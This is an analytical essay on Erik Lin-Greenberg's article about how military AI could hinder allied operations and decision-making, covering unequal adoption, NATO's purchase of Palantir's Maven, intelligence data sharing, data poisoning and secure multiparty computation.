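# Erik Lin-Greenberg's "Allies and Artificial Intelligence" on AI as an obstacle to alliance operations

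## The article and its thesis

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence: Obstacles to Operations and Decision-Making*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued that military artificial intelligence (AI) could make it harder for allied states to fight and make decisions together. The article appeared in the spring 2020 issue of the Texas National Security Review (volume 3, issue 2, pages 56 to 76). Lin-Greenberg was then a postdoctoral fellow at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, and was about to become an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His research deals with how drones, cyber warfare and other military technologies shape conflict, according to the notes to *Keeping the Russians Out, the Americans In, and the Computers Down?*, a War on the Rocks podcast interview about the article. He also wrote a shorter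 essay on the same subject for *Policy Roundtable*, a set of papers that Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues introduced.

Governments were already calling for allied cooperation on AI when Lin-Greenberg wrote the article. The United States and Singapore had announced an AI partnership in June 2019, and Germany's national strategy favoured joint research with leading countries. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by the US Congress, warned that coalitions would become less effective unless allies coordinated "early and often". Lin-Greenberg complained that this advice overlooked the obstacles to cooperation.

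Lin-Greenberg found little help in the scholarship. Research on alliances had examined why states form them, how they design them, and whether alliances deter rivals and last. Apart from studies of nuclear weapons, much of it had ignored particular technologies. Research on military technology had examined how armed forces adopt new weapons and whether those weapons make conflict more likely, and Lin-Greenberg wanted to extend that work to cooperation between states. The nuclear studies are an imperfect guide to AI. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024), an article in the Naval War College Review, points out that the eventual military use of AI is often less tangible than that of radar or nuclear weapons.

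Lin-Greenberg writes in his abstract that scholars and policymakers "have yet to explore" the problem. In a footnote he cites one exception, a December 2018 policy brief by Martin Dufour for the NATO Defense College. Dufour traced NATO's cohesion to burden-sharing and interoperability, the ability of members' forces to work together, and thought that cohesion and interoperability were both under growing strain. In passages quoted in the college's *New RD Publication* (2018), he singled out AI among the emerging technologies and warned that its "asymmetrical adoption" by different allies could lead to serious interoperability problems, which is also one of Lin-Greenberg's premises.

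Others appear in a commentary he might have added to the footnote. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances* (2017) described an enemy who releases doctored recordings to discredit an ally's intelligence, or a faked video of an allied leader questioning the war, timed to coincide with a ground advance. It also predicted that governments would hesitate to join a fight in which they had no say over the machines' killing but took all the blame for it. So the gap was more in scholarship than in policy commentary. Lin-Greenberg's contribution was to gather such worries into one argument, add to them, and tie them to what political scientists already knew about why alliances struggle.

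### Why allies find it hard to act together

States that go to war alongside others gain legitimacy and help. When many governments back an operation, people at home and abroad have some reason to think it is justified. The participants can also share the burden by dividing the military tasks, costs and risks among themselves. Each state can then specialise in what it does well, rather than supplying all the personnel and equipment as it would if it fought alone.

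Lin-Greenberg uses the word "alliance" for partnerships ranging from treaty alliances to looser coalitions. A treaty alliance such as NATO rests on written obligations and has standing institutions. A coalition is an ad hoc grouping for one limited purpose, and it often dissolves once the job is done. George W. Bush, for example, brought together a coalition of more than three dozen countries for the Iraq War in 2003.

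Each member of an alliance has its own equipment, tactics, language and secrecy rules, so forces that are capable on their own may be unable to operate together. The ability to do so, with compatible equipment and procedures, is called "interoperability", and it can fail for ordinary reasons. Lin-Greenberg recounts in the roundtable essay that during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, some members' encrypted radios could not communicate with those of other members.

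Allies also have difficulty agreeing on what to do. Each government answers to its own public and pursues its own interests, so consultation takes time, and two standing fears make it harder. One is abandonment, in which an ally does not come to one's aid. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags one into an unwanted war (some scholars call this "chain-ganging"). Governments often keep the terms of an alliance vague to avoid entrapment, but this makes it harder to agree on a common course in a crisis.

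Scholars disagree about how real the danger of entrapment is. Lin-Greenberg cites Michael Beckley's 2015 article *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* for the view that others have overstated it. The dispute weakens Lin-Greenberg's argument less than it might seem to, because part of it concerns rivals who exploit allies' fears, and leaders can act on a fear even if the historical record doesn't support it.

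### What military AI mostly is

Lin-Greenberg defines AI broadly, as machines' ability to perform tasks that traditionally require human intelligence. He wrote in 2020 that most AI was "narrow", meaning software built for one specific task. His typical example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to analyse drone video. Another is Japan's plan to fit its P-1 patrol aircraft with software that identifies ships. Much of the writing on the subject was about autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention, but these were only one of many uses. He describes AI as an "enabler" that makes existing tasks and systems more efficient, not as a military capability in itself.

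*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, sorts military uses of AI by whether a system takes a direct part in lethal force and how much of the decision people hand over to it. The uses range from decision-support software, which offers options that a person can accept or reject, to weapons that act without anyone authorising the attack at the time. Most of Lin-Greenberg's examples are closer to decision-support software, so his thesis does not depend on "killer robots" becoming common.

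Scholars disagreed about how much military AI existed in 2020. Lin-Greenberg wrote that many regional and global powers had already fielded AI-enabled systems. In the same roundtable as his essay, the engineer Missy Cummings wrote that very few deployed military systems relied on AI, and that the automated flight controls of drones did not count because they followed fixed rules. The disagreement was partly about what counts as AI. Still, if Cummings was even roughly right, Lin-Greenberg was describing obstacles to a kind of warfare that had barely begun, and he would have had few cases to learn from.

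That excuse no longer holds. Jungherr and colleagues call military AI a fixture of modern conflict, citing autonomous drones and ground robots in Ukraine and reports that AI helped select targets for the US air strikes on Iran in 2026. They also support Lin-Greenberg's view that fully autonomous lethal systems are a small part of military AI, calling them "only an edge case" among military uses.

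His picture of AI as narrow, single-task tools now looks less accurate. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey the systems that armed forces use or may soon use, from intelligence analysis and weapons to logistics and office work. These now include large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting reports and briefings. They also describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors and lets users ask questions in plain English.

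### The argument and its strength

Lin-Greenberg identifies three obstacles to conducting operations and three to making decisions. In each case, AI affects a difficulty that allies already faced.

| Area | Obstacle | What AI would do | The older difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Unequal adoption | Leave some allies unable to take on tasks that depend on AI | Uneven budgets, skills and equipment |
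| Operations | Barriers to data sharing | Create a need for large amounts of sensitive data in compatible formats | Secrecy about intelligence; separate national networks |
| Operations | Enemy deception | Help rivals to forge orders and intelligence reports | Unfamiliar partners in a multinational chain of command |
| Decisions | Shorter deadlines | Speed up detection and attack on both sides | Slow consultation among governments |
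| Decisions | Uncertainty about machine outputs | Produce conclusions that no one can fully explain, and that some allies trust more than others | Different national attitudes to risk |
| Decisions | Disinformation between allies | Make convincing fakes of allied leaders | Fears of abandonment and entrapment |

The rows cover several technologies. The data problem arises mainly with software that learns to recognise objects, the shorter deadlines come from faster command networks and weapons, and the forgeries come from programs that generate video and sound. Wood and colleagues object to this breadth in debates about "AI" because a criticism that holds for one type of system often fails for another. They want writers to name the system they mean, and Lin-Greenberg usually does so in each example. But the objection still matters when weighing the thesis as a whole, because good evidence that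 deepfakes confuse commanders would not support the claim about data, and an alliance that solved its data problem might be as slow to decide as before.

In his central statement of the thesis, Lin-Greenberg writes that AI "could" hamper both multinational operations and decisions. He grants that barriers to military cooperation "are not new" and says that AI "may intensify" them. But he is not consistently this cautious. In the abstract he calls the challenges "unique", in the section on deadlines he writes that AI "will compress" the time for deliberation, and in the roundtable essay he states the whole thesis as a claim that AI "will complicate" multinational operations. His evidence supports only the cautious version, which is the fairest one to hold him to.

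Lin-Greenberg also writes that the obstacles are "not insurmountable". In the roundtable essay, he compares AI with GPS and nuclear weapons, which allies managed to build into their operations and plans. He devotes much of the article to remedies: formal agreements, common data standards, cryptography that protects shared data, and authority that political leaders give to commanders in advance.

Lin-Greenberg also expects AI to cause more trouble for loose coalitions than for formal alliances like NATO, because coalitions often lack the trust that comes with a treaty and the institutions that strengthen ties and coordination. This claim is more specific and more open to doubt. It is plausible for data sharing, where a government has to believe that its partner will keep a secret, but less obvious for the speed of decisions. In the roundtable essay he observes that agreement becomes harder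 as the number of members grows, so by that reasoning a coalition of four like-minded states might well decide faster than NATO, which then had 29 members. The article contains no comparison that would settle the matter.

Lin-Greenberg combines propositions from alliance theory with what was known about AI and reasons about what would follow. Historical and recent cases illustrate the steps. Some show allies failing to cooperate for reasons unrelated to AI, as when US officials withheld intelligence from South Vietnam. Others show AI used outside any alliance, as when criminals cloned an executive's voice to steal from a British energy firm in 2019. None shows an AI system disrupting an allied operation or a decision among allies. The cases make each mechanism believable, but they don't show how often it would operate or how much harm it would do.

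Lin-Greenberg calls the article "a first step" and "a framework for future hypothesis testing". The questions he leaves for others include whether national security officials trust information from AI more or less than information from other sources, and whether military leaders from some countries are more willing to rely on it than those from others, and if so, why. He suggests experiments with alliance decision-makers and case studies that draw on interviews with senior officials.

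### What would count as an effect of AI

If the difficulties are old, an example of allies struggling with AI does not by itself support the thesis. If one member's targeting software could not exchange messages with another's, that would repeat the Kosovo radio problem. AI would add a new difficulty if the software did not work well until a partner handed over files revealing how good its satellites are, which the radios never required. *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes interoperability problems that predate the recent boom in machine learning from the new challenges AI brings.

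AI might also help allies cooperate. Lin-Greenberg aims to investigate how technology can "both stymie and advance cooperation", but he gives far more space to how it stymies cooperation. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI may at last overcome the differences in procedures, systems and doctrine that have always slowed coalitions down, and become the "connective tissue" of multinational forces. Translation software seems able to reduce at least one of the old barriers Lin-Greenberg lists, the different languages that allied troops speak.

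Assessing each of the six obstacles therefore requires asking what AI adds to a difficulty that allies already had, and whether AI could also reduce that difficulty.

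## Unequal adoption and the sharing of military burdens

Allies have always differed in what they can bring to a war, and Lin-Greenberg argues that AI could widen the difference. Allies differ in money, technical skill and public willingness to accept military AI, so some will field it and others will not, dividing an alliance into AI "haves" and "have-nots". If AI becomes necessary for fighting, the have-nots can contribute less. The haves must then take on more of the work, and they may complain that the others are not doing their share.

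As long as AI only makes some tasks quicker or cheaper, an ally without it can still supply infantry, ships or airfields. Lin-Greenberg grants that allies with AI could then specialise in AI-related work. Sharing the work becomes a problem when an ally needs AI even to do its own part, for instance because its units cannot otherwise join the network that assigns targets. He does not say which tasks would require AI first.

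Lin-Greenberg supports his claim that allies differ in capacity partly with a 2019 index of governments' readiness to use AI. Britain, Germany and the United States scored well, while Spain, Turkey and Montenegro scored lower. The index covers government work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about armed forces. His more direct evidence is that many of NATO's poorer members were spending their defence money on conventional forces and on updating Cold War hardware. The United States, by contrast, had set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to coordinate its military programmes. In a November 2026 brief, the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS, 2026), a think tank in Tallinn, still describes adoption across NATO's European members as uneven.

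### Kosovo and the comparison with software

Lin-Greenberg cites NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo as a precedent. Many members had few precision-guided munitions (bombs and missiles that steer towards a target) and often lacked the training to use them. Responsibility for the air campaign therefore fell to a few allies.

The case supports the middle step of his argument well, because a gap in technology did produce an unequal burden, even within a formal alliance with decades of joint planning. It gives less support to the last step, because he cites no evidence that the better-equipped allies resented the others or that the imbalance kept NATO from its objectives. He writes only that burden-sharing might be critical in a larger conflict.

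The comparison with Kosovo may also apply only partly to software. A guided bomb can be used only once, and each ally must pay for every bomb it stocks. An extra copy of a program costs very little, and several governments can buy one system together, so in that respect the AI gap should be easier to close than the Kosovo gap. But the allies of 1999 were short of training as well as bombs, and a software licence doesn't supply people who know how to use a program and when to doubt it, or the sensors, networks and data the program depends on.

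AI might even help poorer militaries catch up. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), cites Delta, Ukraine's command-and-control system. Delta combines drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals from every branch of the armed forces, whichever company made the equipment. Analysing the combined data can reveal targets that no single sensor would detect, and that once took fleets of expensive aircraft or satellites to find. Ukraine is much poorer than most NATO members, yet ECFR rates Delta above the systems that European armies use, many of which cannot easily share data even within one country. If ECFR is right, poor integration holds back some of Europe's weaker militaries more than a lack of money does. Still, Ukraine built Delta in a war for survival, and governments at peace may find it harder to make rival services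 and manufacturers cooperate.

### Public consent

Voters may oppose military AI even when their government can afford it. Lin-Greenberg cites an Ipsos poll, published in January 2019, in which 74% of respondents in South Korea and 72% in Germany opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% in the United States. South Korea and Germany together host more than 60,000 American troops. Lin-Greenberg suggests that in a future war either government might object to an ally using such weapons on its territory.

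Germany fits awkwardly into the division between haves and have-nots, because Lin-Greenberg lists it both among the states with the industry, money and bureaucracy to adopt military AI and among those whose public might stand in the way. An ally can evidently be a have for one use of AI and a have-not for another. He acknowledges that autonomous weapons and AI are distinct, but he treats opposition to the weapons as a sign of trouble for military AI more broadly because he says the public often conflates the two.

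Later evidence suggests that people treat autonomous killing as a special case. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked about lethal and non-lethal versions of decision support systems, systems with a person "in the loop", and fully autonomous systems. Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

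Jungherr and colleagues also tested what predicted these attitudes. A belief that AI in general is beneficial was the strongest predictor of support across the six uses, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that some respondents regard military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary.

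The 2019 survey recorded opposition to one class of weapon, whereas the 2026 survey measured support for six uses and did not include South Korea, so the two do not measure a trend. But the newer results narrow Lin-Greenberg's claim. Public opinion is a plausible obstacle to autonomous weapons and a much weaker one to the analytical and decision-support software that he mostly writes about. Jungherr and colleagues also found only moderate differences between countries. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with greater support, so a common threat may bring allied publics closer. Lin-Greenberg partly anticipated this in a footnote citing research that shows opposition to autonomous weapons falls when rivals acquire them.

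Engineers, like voters, can refuse to support military AI. Google was the first contractor for the Pentagon's Project Maven, but it gave up the work after employees protested in 2018, writing to their chief executive that the company "should not be in the business of war". Lin-Greenberg fears that such refusals will delay new systems and strain relations between governments and technology firms.

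The programme survived, however. According to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, the US Army awarded the software company Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract in 2024 for the Maven Smart System, a product of the original project. The contract's ceiling later rose to almost $1.3 billion. The United States could replace Google because it had other firms to turn to, but an ally with a small technology sector might not have that option.

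Company managers may also set their own conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon had a public dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, which wanted to restrict military uses of its models. Allies that rely on the same American firms could have to accept the outcome of such disputes without taking part in them.

### The split over policy

Differences between governments now look more serious than differences between publics. NATO's policy framework is supposed to give all members an ethical and operational baseline for military AI. According to ICDS, agreement on the framework depended on American leadership. European governments assumed that the United States would stay within the consensus and that AI-enabled weapons bought from American companies would continue to comply with the agreed principles.

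ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has upset that assumption. It cites National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI and for protecting American models from Chinese influence, and a new Pentagon AI strategy with similar aims. It says the United States puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably. ICDS concludes that Washington has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. This conclusion is a judgement about American priorities. Neither faster adoption nor protection from China in itself breaches NATO's principles, and a state could pursue both while testing its systems carefully.

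Even so, the split complicates the division of allies into haves and have-nots, because a rich and capable European ally may adopt AI slowly out of a desire for more safeguards. The United States may see this as a failure to contribute, while the ally may hesitate to use an American system if it no longer trusts the rules under which the Americans built it. European states that belong to both NATO and the European Union must also reconcile two sets of priorities. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes NATO as emphasising interoperability and the EU as emphasising technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology one depends on. It describes "unmanaged decoupling" between the two efforts as a greater danger than the difference in approach.

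### NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System

If some allies cannot develop military AI themselves, the alliance can buy it for common use. NCIA, the agency that buys and runs NATO's information systems, announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that it had finalised the purchase of a NATO version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's military operations. It combines data from many sources and uses large language models and other machine learning for intelligence, targeting and planning.

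NCIA acquired Palantir's Maven six months after stating the requirement, one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reported that the allies had agreed to buy from a single source, and a NATO representative said that nine member nations already used Maven. NATO did not disclose the contract's value, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has full security accreditation for NATO's classified network, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

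This narrows the gap at NATO's headquarters, where officers from have-not countries can now work with the same software as Americans, but it does much less for the forces those countries send. A brigade without modern sensors or a digital network gains little from a better picture at headquarters, and a government that wants Maven for its own troops has to buy it separately. Adamowski (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had done so.

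NATO has taken some precautions against dependence on Palantir. The platform can run AI models from different developers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. By mid-2026 NATO had connected 15 other systems to it, and AFCEA mentions integrated technology from French, German, Finnish and British companies. Janes reports that Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the programme, has written that NATO owns its version and keeps the data on its own servers. These arrangements make it easier to change a model or an add-on, but replacing the platform itself would be much harder, particularly once staff have built their procedures around it.

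Other European governments want to avoid such dependence in their own forces. Denmark signed a seven-year deal that included Maven but later announced that it would look for local replacements, Euronews (2026) reported. The German military has ruled out Palantir, and the head of its cyber defence called it "inconceivable" for now to give industry staff access to the national database. The Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years. France is developing its own platform, Arcadia, and expects to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027.

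Some government and military officials told Reuters that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and operational experience (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, The Jerusalem Post, November 2026). A person familiar with Germany's shortlist said that the candidates could within a year provide about 80% of what Germany needs. Germany would accept a weaker system, at least at first, in return for control over its data.

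These choices reflect a fear that a supplier's government could restrict how an ally fights. ECFR recounts a precedent from Ukraine. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, but the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules, so Ukraine at first could not fire the missiles at targets inside Russia without Washington's approval. An ally that buys its hardware at home can therefore still face such restrictions if the weapon relies on foreign software and data.

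Common purchase has therefore narrowed the gap between allies with AI and those without it, while drawing attention to their dependence on the ally that leads in AI. Lin-Greenberg expected allies with AI to complain about those that lacked it, but much of the friction in 2026 comes from European governments' worries about this dependence. Their national alternatives may also revive the older problem of incompatible equipment, now among allies that all have AI. At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO members promised to make their drones, AI models and planned "warfighting cloud" interoperable, but ECFR points out that they still have to decide whose standards to use.

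### Remedies and their limits

Lin-Greenberg's remedies deal more with consent and skill than with money. He wants allies to agree in advance on the types of operation in which they will use AI. The partnership the United States and Singapore announced in 2019 focused on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. He thinks politicians and the public will accept narrow, non-combat agreements more readily, and that the lessons will carry over to other operations. The 2026 survey supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because disaster relief gives allies no practice in deciding who may authorise a machine to kill, the question that makes the public most uneasy.

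NATO has not settled that question either. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that the alliance has largely succeeded in making autonomous machines work together but has not agreed on the authority under which they act. Two allies may operate the same chain of sensors and weapons but have different national thresholds for permitting lethal action. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in a machine-readable form before joining a shared system. This would spare commanders some surprises in wartime. But it would not give any have-not more AI, and a have with strict limits would still leave the most contested tasks to others.

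To build skills, Lin-Greenberg suggests a corps of specialists who would learn about AI in graduate programmes or private firms and then staff alliance-run centres and laboratories. He also wants allies to use AI in wargames and exercises, where mistakes do less harm. NATO has taken similar steps with its Maven software. More than 100 people attended a training event at its exercise centre in Norway in August 2025, which offered one course for general users and another for developers, according to Joint Warfare Centre (2025). NATO had first included the software in an exercise that May and planned a more demanding test in Steadfast Duel, another exercise later that year. These efforts address the lack of training that Kosovo exposed, but course attendance does not show whether the less equipped members can now contribute more to an operation.

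A small state may not have to stay behind in AI. Lin-Greenberg points out that Estonia, despite its small territory and weak conventional forces, used its expertise in cyber warfare to take a leading role in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine. He expects that allies who master AI early could gain similar influence over the alliance's norms, standards and strategy. The comparison is most convincing for doctrine and for clever use of existing software, where a few good specialists can achieve a lot. It is less convincing for advanced models. ICDS, itself based in Estonia, calls for national and collective efforts to build "an entire European AI ecosystem", which is far more than one small state could manage through expertise alone.

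## Sharing the data that military AI needs

An ally that has bought or built an AI system still needs data for it, and the best data may belong to someone else. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of a program that classifies images to find surface-to-air missile sites. Engineers train it on pictures of known missile sites and of other facilities until it can tell them apart. Once it is in service, satellites and reconnaissance aircraft must keep supplying it with new pictures in a format it can read. Allies can help one another at both stages, because some are better placed than others to watch a shared rival.

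He also writes that more training data makes such a system more accurate. This is usually true if the labels are right and the extra pictures show something new. Ten thousand pictures of one site in summer would teach a classifier little about a different site under snow. An ally's archive is useful mainly because it covers other places, seasons and types of sensor.

### Raw data and finished intelligence

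Governments often share only finished intelligence, meaning reports or briefings that give conclusions but omit most details about sources. A government might tell a partner that a missile battery has moved to a valley without revealing whether it learned this from a satellite, an intercepted radio call or an informant. The partner can act on the report but learns little about how the sender gathers intelligence.

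A classifier can't learn to recognise missile sites from a report like that. It may need raw data, such as image files and intercepted signals, along with technical details like the wavelengths of light an object reflects or the characteristics of a radar's emissions. These details can expose what a state's sensors can and cannot do. One picture reveals a little, such as how sharp the camera is, but thousands could also show how often the satellites pass over and which areas they miss. AI therefore requires allies to share far more material than they usually do, and in a less processed form. This is perhaps the most novel of the difficulties Lin-Greenberg describes.

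Lin-Greenberg writes only that AI "may require" such data sharing. His caution is justified, because each ally could instead train a model on its own data and share the results. In a speech reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described what might then go wrong. In his hypothetical case, two members label their own images differently, train separate models on them, and send a NATO commander contradictory reports. To choose between the reports, the commander would need to know which model produced each one, what data and assumptions went into it, and how much confidence it deserves.

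Finished intelligence normally leaves out this kind of detail. An ally that withholds its images may still have to describe them if it wants others to rely on its model. A description reveals much less than the files would, so the workaround is useful, but partners can no longer simply read the conclusion as they did before.

### Political and technical barriers

Governments have several reasons to withhold data even from close allies. During the Vietnam War, American officials hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers in the South Vietnamese forces would pass it to the enemy. They also worried that the intelligence would reveal American plans that conflicted with the South Vietnamese government's priorities. An ally may also misuse the data. Lin-Greenberg writes that, more recently, Turkey may have targeted Kurdish forces in northern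 Syria using intelligence it had received for operations against Islamic State.

Both cases show why a government might distrust a partner, and such fears probably apply more strongly to raw files than to reports. But the cases involve different fears, and better computer security would help with only some of them. It might have reduced the risk of leaks in Saigon, but it would not stop an ally from using information it was entitled to receive for a purpose the sender disliked.

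Other barriers are technical. The US military struggles to gather its own data for AI. It keeps video from its reconnaissance aircraft on several networks and in different formats. Contractors treat much of the data from the weapons and sensors they build as their own property, so no one else can analyse it until they release it. Across an alliance, the same type of data might sit on hundreds of networks. Someone has to find it, move it out of a classified national system and convert it into a common format. Lin-Greenberg infers that alliances will have more trouble than the United States has had alone. That is likely for NATO as a whole, though a small ally with one modern network might be easier to connect than some parts of the American military.

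Recent accounts from NATO mention both kinds of barrier. A June 2025 study by NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC, 2025) found that "national caveats", the restrictions that governments attach to what they share, and a lack of standardization made it harder to exchange information for air and space operations. Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said that members already had enough sensors to track many air threats but kept the data in incompatible systems, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). Zuber and Herr (2026) conclude in *Fusion on paper or in practice?* that NATO is short of speed, integration and trust rather than sensors. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published their brief with funding from Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to NATO, but NATO's own officials agree with them on this point.

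None of these accounts establishes which barrier matters more, and the answer affects how much AI itself might help allies share data. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, a November 2026 report on NATO's Maven software, describes the system as transforming how the alliance takes in and tags data. If software can do much of the sorting and converting, the technical barrier should shrink, but governments could still refuse to release their files.

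### Poisoned data

Data that allies do share may be unsafe to use. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts false or altered data so that an AI system learns or reports the wrong thing. Lin-Greenberg cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned the data of a program that recognised street signs, so that it mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. An enemy who did the same to military images could make a classifier miss a missile site or mistake a civilian building for one. The allies might kill civilians if they didn't notice the tampering, and if they did notice, they would have to clean the data or go back to checking images by hand.

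Anyone who uses AI runs this risk, but an alliance that pools its data also depends on the security of every contributor. Some members protect their networks better than others, and a rival can choose the easiest target. Suppose, for illustration, that each of NATO's 32 members independently had a 2% chance of a successful intrusion in a given year. The chance of at least one intrusion would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The false data could then affect systems that every member uses, including those with excellent security.

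Pooling data can also protect against poisoning, a benefit Lin-Greenberg does not discuss. If one ally's images show an empty field where two others' images show a missile battery, analysts have a reason to investigate that an ally working alone would lack. This only works if several allies watch the same place and someone can examine each ally's data separately. The street-sign experiment shows that poisoning is possible, but Lin-Greenberg cites no case of anyone poisoning an alliance's data.

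### Agreements, formats and networks

Lin-Greenberg's first remedy is formal agreements that set out what each state owes the others, which makes it harder to back out. His best example is the 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Each side promised to give the other all its raw intercepts "continuously, currently, and without request", as well as its finished reports and technical material. An appendix gave detailed guidance on interception equipment, decryption and translation. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also belong to the resulting partnership, known as the Five Eyes.

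The agreement shows that states can share raw material in bulk for decades, but it is a less encouraging model for NATO. Five states form 10 pairs, whereas NATO's 32 members form 496. One treaty could cover them all, but in each pair one government may distrust the other. If everything goes into one pool, a state will contribute only what it would show to the member it trusts least. Britain and the United States had also just fought a world war side by side when they made their agreement. Lin-Greenberg accepts that arrangements will vary with the states involved, and that some will cover only limited data for a single operation.

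Trust can sometimes substitute for a formal agreement. In ISS Tracker's *NATO governance policies need updating*, Lynch recalls that allies shared intelligence within days at the start of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although the decisions should have taken weeks. Images and assessments moved through channels that on paper required approvals, because the people at each end knew and trusted one another. This is one official's recollection, but it suggests that written rules can lag behind what allies are willing to do in an emergency. Training a classifier, however, takes a large and steady supply of files and often has to happen before the emergency begins.

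Allies must also agree on how to store and label their data. NATO already has standardization agreements, in which members accept common equipment, formats or procedures in areas as varied as aerial refuelling and satellite imagery. Lin-Greenberg suggests extending these agreements to the data that AI uses and the security measures that protect that data from poisoning. Lynch similarly wants common labels and common documentation for AI models.

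A standard of this sort would make shared files usable, but members could still decline to share them. Even agreement on formats may have less effect than expected. Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, notes that NATO has no authority to enforce its own standards and that restrictions and reliance on voluntary contributions still limit its shared surveillance. Zuber and Herr want members to make common data standards compulsory for new surveillance equipment. That would be a bigger change than writing another standard, because governments would have to give up some freedom over what they buy.

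The war in Afghanistan provides a more practical precedent. The NATO-led force there included personnel from more than three dozen states, whose computer networks at first could not generally communicate with one another. The force therefore had no common picture for surveillance or for coordinating artillery strikes. NATO planners drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built the Afghan Mission Network, which let participants exchange information from headquarters down to units in the field. (The article calls the force the International Stabilization and Assistance Force; its name was the International Security Assistance Force.)

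NATO also used the network as the foundation for a successor, now called Federated Mission Networking, which connects members' systems outside Afghanistan. NATO planned to link a new space data system to the successor, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO investing 728M in new space capabilities including a new data lake* (2025), and an official said the link would support applications such as Maven. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for modernising NATO's forces, still lists data sharing among the areas that need practical work.

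This is good evidence that allies can overcome the technical barriers, even in a force with many members from outside the alliance. It is weaker evidence that they can overcome secrecy. Troops who fight next to one another urgently need to exchange the positions of friendly and enemy units, and much of that information is soon out of date. A government can more easily delay sharing its archive on a rival's missile sites, and that archive keeps its value for years. Lin-Greenberg grants that building a shared network is very different from building AI systems that work together.

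### Computing with hidden data

Governments that will not show one another their data may still be able to use it jointly. Lin-Greenberg proposes secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Medical and financial analysts already use it on data that privacy rules protect. He imagines allies feeding their intelligence into such a system at an alliance centre. The system would return information about possible targets and hide what each state contributed.

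In a small example of one version of the method, allies A, B and C have counted 4, 7 and 2 missile sites in three separate areas. They want the total but won't reveal their own counts. They do all their sums "modulo 100", keeping only the last two digits. Ally A splits its 4 into three numbers, called shares. It picks 61 and 25 at random, then chooses 18 so that the three add up to 104, which is 4 modulo 100. B and C do the same with their counts, and each ally sends one share to each of three separate share-holders.

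| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally A's shares | 61 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Ally B's shares | 40 | 52 | 15 | 7 |
| Ally C's shares | 33 | 9 | 60 | 2 |
| Published sums | 34 | 86 | 93 | 13 |

Each holder adds up its own column and publishes only the last two digits of the sum. Holder 1 gets 134 and publishes 34, while the others publish 86 and 93. The three published numbers add up to 213, so everyone learns that the total is 13. Holder 1 has seen A's 61 but can't learn anything about A's count from it. Even someone with two of A's shares couldn't work out the count, because the missing share could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 99.

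Anyone who combines all three of A's shares can work out the count, so the holders must keep them separate. This affects Lin-Greenberg's proposal because if an alliance centre held every share, its staff could reconstruct every secret, and members would have to trust it as much as if they had handed over the data. The centre could still run the system, but different organisations, perhaps the allies themselves, would have to hold the shares.

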